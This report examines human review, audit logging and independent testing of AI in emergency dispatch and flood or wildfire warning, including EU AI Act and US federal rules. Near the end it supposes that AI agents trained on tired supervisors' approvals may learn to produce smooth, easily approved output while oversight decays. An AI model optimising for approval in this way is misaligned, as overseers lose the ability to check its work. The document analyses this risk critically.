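# Human Review, Audit Trails and Independent Verification of AI in Emergency Management

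## AI in emergency decisions and the three safeguards

Emergency management means preparing for, responding to and recovering from floods, fires, storms, earthquakes and medical emergencies. Police, fire and ambulance services share this work with weather and flood forecasters and civil protection agencies. Many of these organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means software that has learned patterns from past data such as recorded emergency calls, satellite images or decades of weather observations. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that European science academies wrote for the European Commission, covers uses including early warning, damage mapping, evacuation routing, situation reports and chatbots for the public.

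Most of this software is AI decision support, which predicts, ranks, recommends or drafts while a person or agency remains responsible for the decision. Its output is sometimes wrong, and in an emergency a wrong output can cost a life. Lawmakers and expert bodies therefore tend to ask for some mix of three safeguards: a person who reviews the output, a record that lets others reconstruct the decision, and an independent test.

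### Who decides, and how fast

The call-taker has to find out where the caller is and what is wrong, and has seconds to recognise something like a cardiac arrest. The Danish company Corti makes software that analyses the audio during the call. Danish research showed that it detected cardiac arrest faster than human dispatchers but with more false positives, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026).

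The dispatcher, who in many centres also takes the call, decides what to send and how urgently, usually within a minute or two. Seattle's fire department has used Corti's software for this kind of decision since December 2023. The software analyses every medical 911 call and alerts the dispatcher when one looks suitable for a nurse advice line instead of an immediate ambulance.

Duty forecasters work further ahead. According to the Environment Agency's *What happens at our flood forecasting centre* (2016), the centre for England and Wales runs day and night and forecasts flood risk for the next five days so that police and fire services can put people and equipment in the right place. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using AI weather models in 2025 as one of several sources of guidance. A forecaster may have hours to assess a hurricane's track, but sometimes only minutes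 to assess a flash flood.

An incident commander runs the response on the ground, deciding which street to search and when to pull a crew out. The commander makes these decisions in minutes, sometimes less, and keeps revising them. The AIDERS research project uses AI to analyse sensor data from drones for incident commanders, as Kuglitsch and colleagues describe in Eos (2024), the magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

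Depending on the country, a mayor, governor or minister may be the official who orders an evacuation. That official can have a day or more to decide before a hurricane, but only an hour in a wildfire. Software can compute the routes, but deciding whether to empty a hospital based on a forecast that may be wrong involves a moral trade-off, and SAPEA advises against handing any such decision to an AI tool.

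These times are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary with the agency and the hazard, but they differ enough that "human review" can mean quite different things. A hurricane forecaster can spend part of a shift comparing models, but a call-taker can only glance at a pop-up while listening to a frightened caller.

### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

Three common terms describe how much control people keep over an AI system. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the system's output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts within set limits while a person watches and can intervene. In fully automatic operation, the system acts without routine supervision, though someone can normally still switch it off.

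None of this is a property of the model. For example, a river model might estimate the flow past a town that floods when the flow exceeds a certain threshold.

- **In the loop:** when the estimate crosses the threshold, a duty officer gets a draft warning, compares it with the rain gauges, and sends it or doesn't.
- **On the loop:** the warning goes out after ten minutes unless the officer stops it.
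- **Fully automatic:** the warning goes out at once.

The model, the data and the threshold are the same each time, but the result differs if the officer does nothing. If the officer is asleep, busy or unsure, no warning goes out when they are in the loop, but one does when they are on the loop.

England has had a real case of such a switch. Duty officers there normally issue flood warnings by hand. During a period of industrial action the Environment Agency announced that its existing forecasting systems would send standardised river-flood warnings automatically whenever too few officers were available. France runs an automatic service all the time. Its Vigicrues Flash system estimates river flows every 15 minutes from measured rainfall and, when it detects a risk of significant flooding, messages the municipalities and departments that have subscribed, according to Vigicrues (2016). (The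 French system is a conventional hydrological model, and the English notice makes no mention of AI. The question of control is the same.)

French state forecasters supervise about 22,000 of the country's 120,000 kilometres of river. *A new French flash flood warning service* (2016) traces the need for a further service to severe floods in small catchments outside that network. The automatic service covers some of those rivers (Météo-France, 2024). Without it, a village on one of them would probably have received no warning. Nobody reviews the automatic warnings before they are sent, but the mayor who receives one still has to decide what to do about it. Whether a human is "in the loop" therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to the decision to issue a warning or the decision about how to respond.

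*New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) describes an AI voice agent that the city's 911 centre uses for repeat reports of car crashes. The agent answers only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that responders already know about. It asks whether the caller is calling about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human operator. Callers who say yes are told that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more to report, and can otherwise hang up.

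This system runs only when every operator is busy, so no operator is free to watch it, although its tight limits make it look like human-on-the-loop. Callers are protected by the narrow task and by their own answers. That may well be enough for a duplicate crash report, but it would be weak protection for a caller with chest pain.

Seattle's arrangement is looser than strict human-in-the-loop review because dispatchers handle the calls themselves and sometimes see a prompt, rather than approving or rejecting each output. The department told Beekman that dispatchers have the final say and face no penalty for ignoring prompts. The prompts still seem to have had an effect. In a news release, the company credited them with a 50% rise in calls sent to the nurse line, which a department spokesperson later corrected to 32%. That increase doesn't show whether the extra diversions were right. The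 department's medical director had also hoped that dispatchers would use the line at more similar rates, but they didn't.

### What each safeguard is for

Human review is meant to stop an error before it does harm. It can do so only in the case under review, and only in the time that case allows.

An audit trail is a time-ordered, protected record of inputs, outputs, human actions and results that lets someone reconstruct a decision and explain an error afterwards. For a Seattle call, it would include the audio, any prompt the software gave or the fact that it gave none, the software version, what the dispatcher did, and what happened to the patient. New Orleans logs and records the calls its voice agent handles, which preserves the input and the conversation, but a recording alone isn't enough because a reviewer would also want to know which crash the software matched the call to and whether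 the caller turned out to need help. An audit trail can only give the person whose call went wrong an explanation, but it can help later callers if someone reads it.

Third-party verification should find the error beforehand. It means testing or inspection by a body independent of both the developer and the agency using the system. The need for independence from both is easy to overlook because developers and agencies also run checks, some of them good.

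*Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) presents a Google model that predicts whether a flash flood is likely in an urban area in the next 24 hours. There was no worldwide record of past flash floods to train it on, so Google used its Gemini language model to identify floods in news reports, then used the resulting dataset to both train and evaluate the flood model. The developers acknowledge that when a real flood goes unreported, a correct alert counts as a false alarm. They reviewed a random 100 alerts per continent by hand and found that many supposed false alarms were real floods. This developer's check was careful, but the same company built the model, created the dataset used to evaluate it and reviewed the errors in that evaluation.

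An agency can also test AI tools itself. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the National Hurricane Center (NHC) and its partners tested AI tools thoroughly before using any of them for operational decisions. He also says the official human forecast is more skilful than any individual model. The NHC's verification report for 2025 shows that official track forecasts beat most models, but the average of Google DeepMind's set of forecasts did slightly better at short range. The NHC deserves some trust for publishing that result, but it is not a third party, since it uses the model and worked directly with Google DeepMind to develop it.

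*When are AI models ready for deployment*, by Maier, Hrachowitz and colleagues, provides an example of independent verification. It proposes a framework for judging whether a model is ready for operational use and applies it to Google's river-flood system. The system was already feeding public forecasts in more than 80 countries by then, which is late for a safeguard meant to find faults before a model is used. The timing will matter more as the model spreads. Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience* announces the release of the river model behind the company's public Flood Hub so that national services can adapt it with their own data. A test of Google's version won't automatically hold for these retrained versions.

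### The reviewer's two tasks

A reviewer checking an AI system's output has two jobs, rejecting false alarms and noticing what the system missed, and the second is usually much harder.

Reviewing wildfire alerts can catch false alarms but not missed fires. Pano AI, a company that uses AI to detect smoke in camera and satellite images, has human analysts verify detections before fire services are notified, as Kuglitsch and colleagues report in Eos. An analyst who looks at a flagged image can see that what looked like smoke is fog. When the software misses a fire, the analyst gets no image to check. To catch that fire, the analyst would have to watch the cameras, which is the work the software is meant to spare people.

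Researchers call it a commission error when a person follows wrong automated advice, and an omission error when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. Both can come from automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information. Two rates describe a reviewer's performance. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer recognises and corrects, and the wrongful override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Both rates are needed because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every false alarm but also rejects every correct output.

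Three measures describe how accurately the system flags emergencies. Sensitivity (or recall) is the share of real emergencies that it flags. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it correctly leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (or precision) is the share of its flags that are correct. These measures can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 calls include 100 cardiac arrests, and the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It would flag 80 of the cardiac arrests and 495 of the other calls, so its positive predictive value would be only about 14%.

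| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the call | 80 | 495 |
| Software stays silent | 20 | 9,405 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 14%, even though both percentages sound respectable. The person who reviews flags will find that roughly six in seven are false and may start to expect it. The 20 missed arrests are among the 9,425 unflagged calls, about one in 471, so no one can find them by reviewing flags.

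Zlydenko and Cohen estimated that US National Weather Service flash-flood warnings have a recall of 22% and a precision of 44%, after converting the warnings to 20-kilometre squares and 24-hour windows to match their own model. These estimates come from another forecaster, and unreported floods lower the precision, but they suggest that flash floods are hard for anyone to predict. Specificity would be a poor measure here because a model that never warned of a flash flood would score 100%. Likewise, Kuglitsch and colleagues cite an encouraging but incomplete result for California's camera network, which correctly identified 77 fires before anyone rang 911 in its first two months. A fuller assessment would also need the number of false alarms and missed fires.

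Whether a wrong flag or a missed one is more dangerous depends on what the flag leads to. When the flag is for cardiac arrest, a false alarm wastes an ambulance, but a miss may be fatal. Seattle's nurse-line prompt instead flags calls as less urgent, so a wrong flag can leave a sick person waiting, while a missed one only sends an unneeded ambulance.

### Why emergencies are hard to review

A second opinion takes seconds that the call-taker may not have, and the centres most tempted to automate are those already short of staff. For some hazards, review is impossible. Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones use motion data from the phones and go out when the estimated magnitude reaches 4.5. There may be only seconds before the shaking arrives, so nobody could approve each alert individually.

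SAPEA points out that extreme events are scarce in training data, that a changing climate shifts the patterns a model has learned, and that models can be overconfident when conditions are unfamiliar. A model's confidence score is therefore least reliable when the reviewer most needs it. Reviewers also lack experience with extreme events. A forecaster may see only one catastrophic flood in a career, and so gets little practice at telling good forecasts of such floods from bad ones.

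Information in an emergency is also incomplete for everyone. SAPEA gives the example of a satellite image that shows how far floodwater has spread but not how many people are trapped without safe drinking water. A reviewer who has only that image can't estimate the number any better than the software can. Review helps when the reviewer has another source of information, such as a phone call to the village or knowledge of which bridge always floods.

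Finally, reviewers often don't learn whether they were right, because the dispatcher hangs up and takes the next call. Seattle doesn't track how long nurse-line callers wait for their ambulances, and the fire department told Beekman that it had no figures to share on whether the AI had improved outcomes for callers. In *Improving 911 operations with artificial intelligence*, a page from the US telecommunications agency (NTIA), a 911 director reports that an AI system took 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them without a call-taker. It's unclear from that number how many of the 2,920 callers should have reached a person. Without that feedback, a dispatcher can't learn when to distrust the software, and an agency can't calculate a catch rate.

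## What laws and official proposals require

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses and classes others as "high-risk". High-risk systems must meet requirements on human oversight, record-keeping, accuracy and documentation. Some duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as an ambulance service. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes.

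The high-risk duties don't apply to emergency software yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as dispatch software, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers blame late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The standards are meant to show developers how to comply in practice. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

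Under Article 111, a system already on the market when the duties start must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the 2024 text also set a final deadline of 2 August 2030. A public dispatch centre that installs software in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two years before the oversight and logging rules apply.

### Which emergency tools count as high-risk

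Point 5(d) of the Act's Annex III lists the emergency uses: systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, systems that dispatch police, fire or medical services or set priorities for dispatching them, and systems that triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add examples of what is and isn't covered. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). Such guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act, but they can't change it.

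The classification depends on the developer's intended purpose for the system, which adding a human reviewer doesn't change. One of the Commission's examples is an assistant that transcribes a live call, compares it with past calls and checks for signs of a life-threatening emergency. The call-taker still decides, but the system is high-risk because it helps to classify the call. Corti's software in Seattle does much the same job, so the high-risk rules would probably apply to a European centre using it.

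| Tool | Status in the Commission's draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts calls to 112, the European emergency number, by urgency and routes responders | High-risk | Classifies calls and sets priorities |
| Flags life-threatening calls in a queue so that a call-taker can answer them sooner | High-risk | Classifies calls, even though a person sets the priority |
| Predicts how a wildfire will develop and recommends where to send staff | High-risk | Recommends where responders should go |
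| Interprets flood or wildfire risk data to help officials place crews in advance | Covered, but exempt | Prepares a decision that analysts and a commander confirm |
| Shows a commander where casualties are and their body temperature | Covered, but exempt | Presents facts without ranking patients |
| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords | Outside | Doesn't evaluate or classify the call |
| Models flood-prone areas or wildfire spread without a link to dispatch | Outside | General forecasting |

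Some of these distinctions are slight. A transcription tool that highlights "not breathing" indicates urgency to the call-taker, even if this isn't called classification. But developers can't avoid the rules by splitting up a product. If the transcript feeds a second program that ranks the call, the European Commission treats the two programs as one high-risk system.

The treatment of wildfire tools is harder to defend. Software that recommends where to send staff is high-risk even though people make the decision, while software that supplies "preparatory intelligence" for placing crews is exempt, partly because people confirm the result. This seems to conflict with the principle that human involvement doesn't affect whether software is high-risk. The Commission says that human involvement can help show that a task is merely preparatory, but that a developer can't earn the exemption just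 by requiring a reviewer. Vendors still have an incentive to describe their recommendations as preparatory intelligence.

Developers who claim the exemption under Article 6(3) must document why the system qualifies before they put it on the market. They must also register it in an EU database and give their assessment to national authorities on request. They can't claim the exemption for a system that profiles people. The high-risk rules on oversight and logs don't apply to exempt systems.

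The Commission gives no example of damage mapping under point 5(d). Its test would exclude software that marks collapsed buildings on satellite images, unless the software's purpose is to decide when or where to send responders. Point 5(d) probably covers a map that ranks streets by rescue priority.

Most early-warning software also falls outside point 5(d). The urban flash-flood model that Zlydenko and Cohen built at Google would be an example, as long as nobody intends it to direct crews. The draft suggests that a disaster forecasting centre may count as an emergency first response service, but its general forecasting software would still fall outside the point. A program whose false alarm could cause a town to be evacuated may therefore not need, under this part of the Act, the oversight and logs required for a program that helps to sort a single call.

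Forecasts arguably need less regulation, because they concern an area and nobody uses them to decide whether a particular caller gets an ambulance. They are also easier to check afterwards. SAPEA contrasts weather prediction, where the forecast can be compared with the observed outcome, with judgements about vulnerability or human behaviour, where the right answer depends on context. Being easy to check may justify lighter regulation, but it doesn't make a wrong warning less harmful, and it only helps if someone does the checking and has good records of what happened.

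### Human oversight under Article 14

Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Developers can build the necessary measures into the software or specify measures for the agency to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

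- understand the system's capabilities and limits well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming a psychological effect, and automation bias is a sensible one to name. But the requirement to "remain aware" of it is weak, because a dispatcher can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong prompt. The article sets no minimum rate for catching errors and no minimum time for review.

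The wording of Article 14 doesn't support a general ban on fully automatic operation, though SAPEA's position that AI in crisis management should enhance human judgement and not replace it might seem to favour one. The article requires that people can monitor the system, override it and stop it, all of which fit a human-on-the-loop arrangement. It doesn't require a person to approve each dispatch beforehand.

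Paragraph 5 makes this fairly clear, because it requires prior approval for remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, and lawmakers chose not to write a similar rule for ambulance dispatch. When a biometric system identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police, migration and asylum uses can be exempt from the two-person rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

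Article 14 still requires effective oversight during use, which would be hard to reconcile with a system that nobody is responsible for watching. Article 26 separately requires the agency to assign that oversight to particular people. If a European centre used the New Orleans voice agent and it counted as high-risk, the centre would have to assign someone to oversee it just when no operator was free. A supervisor might be able to fill that role.

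There is a better argument for prior approval of some dispatch decisions. A stop button helps when a fault continues, such as software repeatedly sending ambulances to the wrong district, but it doesn't help a caller whose cardiac arrest the software has already ranked as minor. Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks", and a regulator could interpret that general phrase to mean that intervening afterwards isn't enough for such a call. A regulator could also argue the opposite, because waiting for approval may delay an ambulance that the software would have sent correctly.

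Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts automation more directly. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An automatic refusal to send an ambulance would very likely count as a significant effect.

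### What the agency has to do

Under Article 26, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is easy to overlook. A dispatcher has little authority if rejecting a recommendation requires permission from a manager who can't be reached for five minutes.

The agency must follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must suspend use and tell the developer or distributor, as well as the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act). After a serious incident, it must inform the developer immediately, then the importer or distributor and the regulator. Public authorities must also register their use of the system in the EU database, and may not use a system that its developer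 hasn't registered.

Article 27 requires a public body to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment describes who the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the agency will do if the harm occurs. The agency sends the results to the regulator. A dispatch centre may benefit most from having to write down its response to a failure before one happens.

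Article 26 requires agencies to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them, but it doesn't say when to do this for an emergency call. Reading a notice to a caller who has just found their father unconscious would be absurd, so agencies will presumably inform people another way, such as through a published notice or a message afterwards. Regulators may have to decide whether that meets the requirement.

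The EU AI Act's training rules became weaker in 2026. Article 4 had required every provider and deployer to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff, but they now have to take measures to support its development. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by the burden on smaller firms. It has less effect on dispatch software, which is high-risk, because Article 26 still requires the people overseeing such systems to have the necessary competence and training. A flood forecasting office whose software is outside the high-risk class may have no training duty under the Act except the weaker one in Article 4.

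None of these articles requires the agency to measure how its reviewers perform. Article 15 requires developers to declare the software's accuracy in the instructions for use, but that figure covers only the software. If a program misses 10% of cardiac arrests, the agency can't learn from the declared accuracy whether call-takers catch most of the missed cases or almost none.

### What the logs must contain

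Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records are meant to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the developer monitor it after sale, and let the agency monitor its operation.

The article requires logs for remote biometric identification to record the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. It doesn't list the fields that a dispatch software log must contain, so there is no explicit requirement to name the dispatcher who accepted or rejected a recommendation.

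An agency could therefore keep lawful logs that fall short of an audit trail. Suppose the software ranks a call as low priority, the dispatcher agrees, and the patient dies in hospital two days later. The software's log might hold the ranking and the time. The dispatcher's action may be in a separate dispatch system and the death in a hospital record. Article 12 requires the AI system to be capable of producing useful logs, but it doesn't require anyone to join these records.

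Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the agency to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so a dispatch service may need to keep them longer. Doing so would be wise, because a complaint or an inquiry into a death can easily begin after six months. Developers must keep the technical documentation available to regulators for ten years, but it describes the product and doesn't record what the system recommended on a particular night.

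Regulators can demand the logs from the developer with a reasoned request. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, but this is narrower than access to the underlying record.

### Who tests the system before it goes on sale

Developers of dispatch software assess for themselves whether it complies with the EU AI Act. Article 43(2) requires developers of the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including emergency systems, to use "internal control", a procedure that doesn't involve a notified body. A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state designates to assess products and that must be independent of the developer.

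Under internal control, the developer checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, the symbol manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU rules. The marking is not proof of an outside test. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the marking, so an agency can quickly check whether one was involved.

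The rules are stricter for biometric systems. Their developers can choose internal control only if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. If these don't exist, or the developer hasn't followed them fully, a notified body must take part in the assessment. The shortage of standards therefore makes outside assessment more likely for biometric systems. Developers of dispatch software, however, assess their own systems whether or not standards exist, and for now they have little agreed guidance on what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

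Some triage software will get an outside assessment by another route, medical device law. If the software qualifies as a medical device, its developer must follow the procedure in that law, which can involve a notified body. This might apply to software that diagnoses a condition from a call, but not to software that only finds the closest fire engine. Two products in the same control room could therefore have had very different checks.

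The responsibility can also shift to the agency. Under Article 25, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and takes on all the provider's duties, if it substantially modifies the system or uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. Data Protection Report points out that this can apply to an organisation that has developed nothing itself. An ambulance service that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank incoming requests might have to assess the system and declare that it conforms. The provider and the user would then be the same body, and the Act still wouldn't require a third-party assessment.

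Article 43 lets the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to the systems in points 2 to 8 without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Capacity is a real problem because outside assessors need staff who understand both machine learning and emergency work. Evidence that self-assessment is failing would presumably strengthen the case for outside assessment, but someone would first have to collect it.

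### The exception for emergencies

Article 46 allows a regulator to authorise a high-risk system before the conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues.

Civil protection and law-enforcement authorities may put a specific system into service before they have that authorisation in a justified situation of urgency, either for exceptional reasons of public security or because of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety. They must request authorisation during or after the use "without undue delay". For example, a civil protection agency facing a dam failure could start using a new system to rank rescue requests that night and apply to the regulator the next morning.

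It's less clear which bodies can use this power and how often. Depending on the country, an ambulance service that belongs to the health system may not be a civil protection authority. A dispatch centre deals with imminent threats to life every day, and if those were enough to justify using the exception, it could become the normal way to introduce software. However, the urgency must be justified and the authority must name a specific system, which suggests a narrower reading.

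The exception relaxes only the timing of the assessment. A regulator can authorise the system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on oversight and logging. Developers normally assess dispatch software themselves, so an agency using the exception skips the developer's own check in the first hours. It later gets a regulator's opinion, which the ordinary route doesn't require, so the emergency route can produce more outside scrutiny in that respect.

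If the regulator refuses, the authority must stop using the system at once and discard "all the results and outputs of such use". This prevents police from continuing to use a face-recognition match they should never have had. In dispatch, however, the ambulances have already gone, and an investigator would need the outputs to find out whether the system sent them to the wrong people. Article 46 doesn't specify how the duty to discard outputs fits with the duty to keep logs. An agency in this position would be wise to ask the regulator before deleting anything.

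### What the European science academies propose

The Emergency Response Coordination Centre, the crisis centre in the Commission's department for civil protection and humanitarian aid, asked for SAPEA's 2025 review. A small working group finished it in under six months, compared with about nine to twelve for a full review. The group set out principles for choosing AI tools rather than rating individual products, partly because ratings would soon be out of date and partly because a flood model that works in one river basin may fail in another.

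Because of that choice, an agency can't learn from the review whether a particular dispatch product is safe. But the reasoning about river basins is sound, and it is also a reason not to rely on a single certificate for every place where a system might run.

SAPEA lists policy options with their advantages and challenges, and leaves the choice to policymakers. Under the options relevant to the three safeguards, the EU could strengthen oversight, transparency and bias mitigation in AI tools, include AI literacy in crisis training, and develop benchmarks and platforms for evaluating tools and sharing what agencies learn. It could also clarify who is legally responsible when agencies work across borders or with private companies. For example, a company in one country might supply a damage map that a second country's rescue team uses in a third. If the map is wrong, all three may have part of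 the record and none may feel responsible for reviewing it.

Shared benchmarks may be the most useful of these options because they could cover forecasting and mapping tools that fall outside the high-risk rules. They could also give developers of dispatch software a firmer standard for assessing themselves. To measure how often reviewers catch a tool's errors, a benchmark would need to include people working with the tool as well as past data.

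### Federal rules in the United States

In the United States, the main AI rules for federal agencies are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to federal bodies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the National Weather Service. It does not cover the systems in Seattle and New Orleans, because city and county 911 centres aren't federal agencies.

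The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies are to presume that some uses qualify, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as dams and emergency services.

The EU test depends on whether a system's purpose is on a list, and general forecasting mostly isn't. The American test, by contrast, could cover a forecasting model if officials base a safety decision mainly on it. But "principal basis" is open to interpretation. A hurricane forecaster who compares an AI model with several others could reasonably call it one input among many, although the same model might dominate the decision on a night when the others disagree and time is short.

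For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it in operation and train the people who use it. It must also provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. It must offer affected people a way to appeal where appropriate, and seek feedback from users and the public. The impact assessment must include an independent review by someone not directly involved in developing the system. That reviewer can work for the same agency, so the review is a useful internal check but isn't third-party verification.

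Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place, and they are supposed to stop high-impact uses that don't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after determining in writing that following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to the Office of Management and Budget. An agency doing emergency work could have a legitimate reason for a waiver, such as an approval step that delays a warning, but it could also use the emergency as an excuse, and the officer who decides works for the agency that wants to use the system.

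### Who requires which safeguard

| Source | Human review | Record | Independent test | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk dispatch and triage systems | Trained people with authority to override and stop the system; no approval of each output | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | None by default; medical device law may require one | Yes, from 2 December 2027, with more time for older systems |
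| EU AI Act, emergency tools exempt under Article 6(3) | No high-risk oversight duty | Developer's written assessment and registration; no duty to keep event logs | None | Yes, for the assessment and registration |
| EU AI Act, general forecasting outside point 5(d) | None under the high-risk rules, unless another category applies | None under the high-risk rules, unless another category applies | None under the high-risk rules, unless another category applies | No high-risk duties under point 5(d) |
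| US memorandum M-25-21, high-impact uses | Suitable oversight and training, with a fail-safe where practicable | Impact assessment and continuing monitoring | Review by someone outside the development work, who may belong to the agency | Yes, for federal agencies, but they can waive practices |
| SAPEA policy options | Stronger oversight and AI literacy in crisis training | More transparency | Shared evaluation benchmarks | No |

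## Arguments and a simple calculation about human review

People who call for human review usually argue that a reviewer may know the area, may notice something missing from the data, can weigh one value against another, and can answer for the decision.

Human reviewers can contribute local knowledge. A dispatcher may know that an address is a care home, or that the quickest road to it floods in heavy rain. Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, gives an example from counter-terrorism. White vans are too common to be suspicious by themselves, but officers on the ground can pick one out from its location, the time and the way someone is driving it. Santoro criticises late human review and thinks that software should learn these cues, but until it does, the officers have information that the software lacks.

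Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability to remove or control. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper on the website of the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, argues that this variation is indispensable and that few of the field's own solutions would work without it. A likely example from emergency work is a call-taker who drops the script because the caller is whispering.

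Arguments for human review based on values and responsibility concern legitimacy more than accuracy. Someone has to decide how many needless evacuations are acceptable to avoid missing one flood, and rainfall data can't settle that. When a decision goes wrong, a person can explain it, apologise and lose their job. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of blame after accidents with automated systems, Elish (2019) accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way.

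But these reasons don't all support putting a person at the end of the process. An agency can settle many value questions in advance, and a named official can answer for a system without approving each output. Only local knowledge and missing data require someone to look at the individual case, and a reviewer who has only the software's map can't supply either.

### The hardest task with the least practice

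*Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), makes the classic argument against relying on a human supervisor. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including the rare and confusing cases. Skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a computer run the plant is clumsier when the computer fails. But the operator needs to be better than average then, because something unusual is going on. An operator who has to step in suddenly also lacks a feel for the current situation. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one.

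Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also argues that if an agency installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, asking the operator to tell when the computer is wrong is an impossible task.

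The argument applies only partly to today's dispatch centres. Seattle's dispatchers still handle the calls themselves, so they stay in practice. It would apply much more to a centre where software dealt with routine calls and passed on only the unusual ones. Bainbridge also reports a concern that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. A dispatch centre could likewise get good results from its reviewers for years, then worse results as experienced staff retired.

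Aviation provides the best reply. Elish notes that highly automated aircraft have made flying significantly safer overall, so passengers can benefit even if pilots lose skills. This is a good defence of automation, but it doesn't show how much pilots' supervision contributes to that benefit. Bainbridge also proposes remedies, including a short period of hands-on control in each shift, simulator practice where that is impossible, and alarms to take over monitoring. She says training must teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because simulators can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of.

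*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps with little human direction. In an emergency centre, an agent might read incoming reports, rank them, contact hospitals and draft a public warning. Its supervisor would have to approve steps faster than anyone could properly read them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people in this position stop paying attention to what they approve, and that leaving the thinking to the agent weakens the judgement they need to supervise it. Also, if developers train the agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may get better at producing smooth text.

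One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. There is some evidence of adaptation, though. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers and found that, besides approving or rejecting an agent's actions, they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result.

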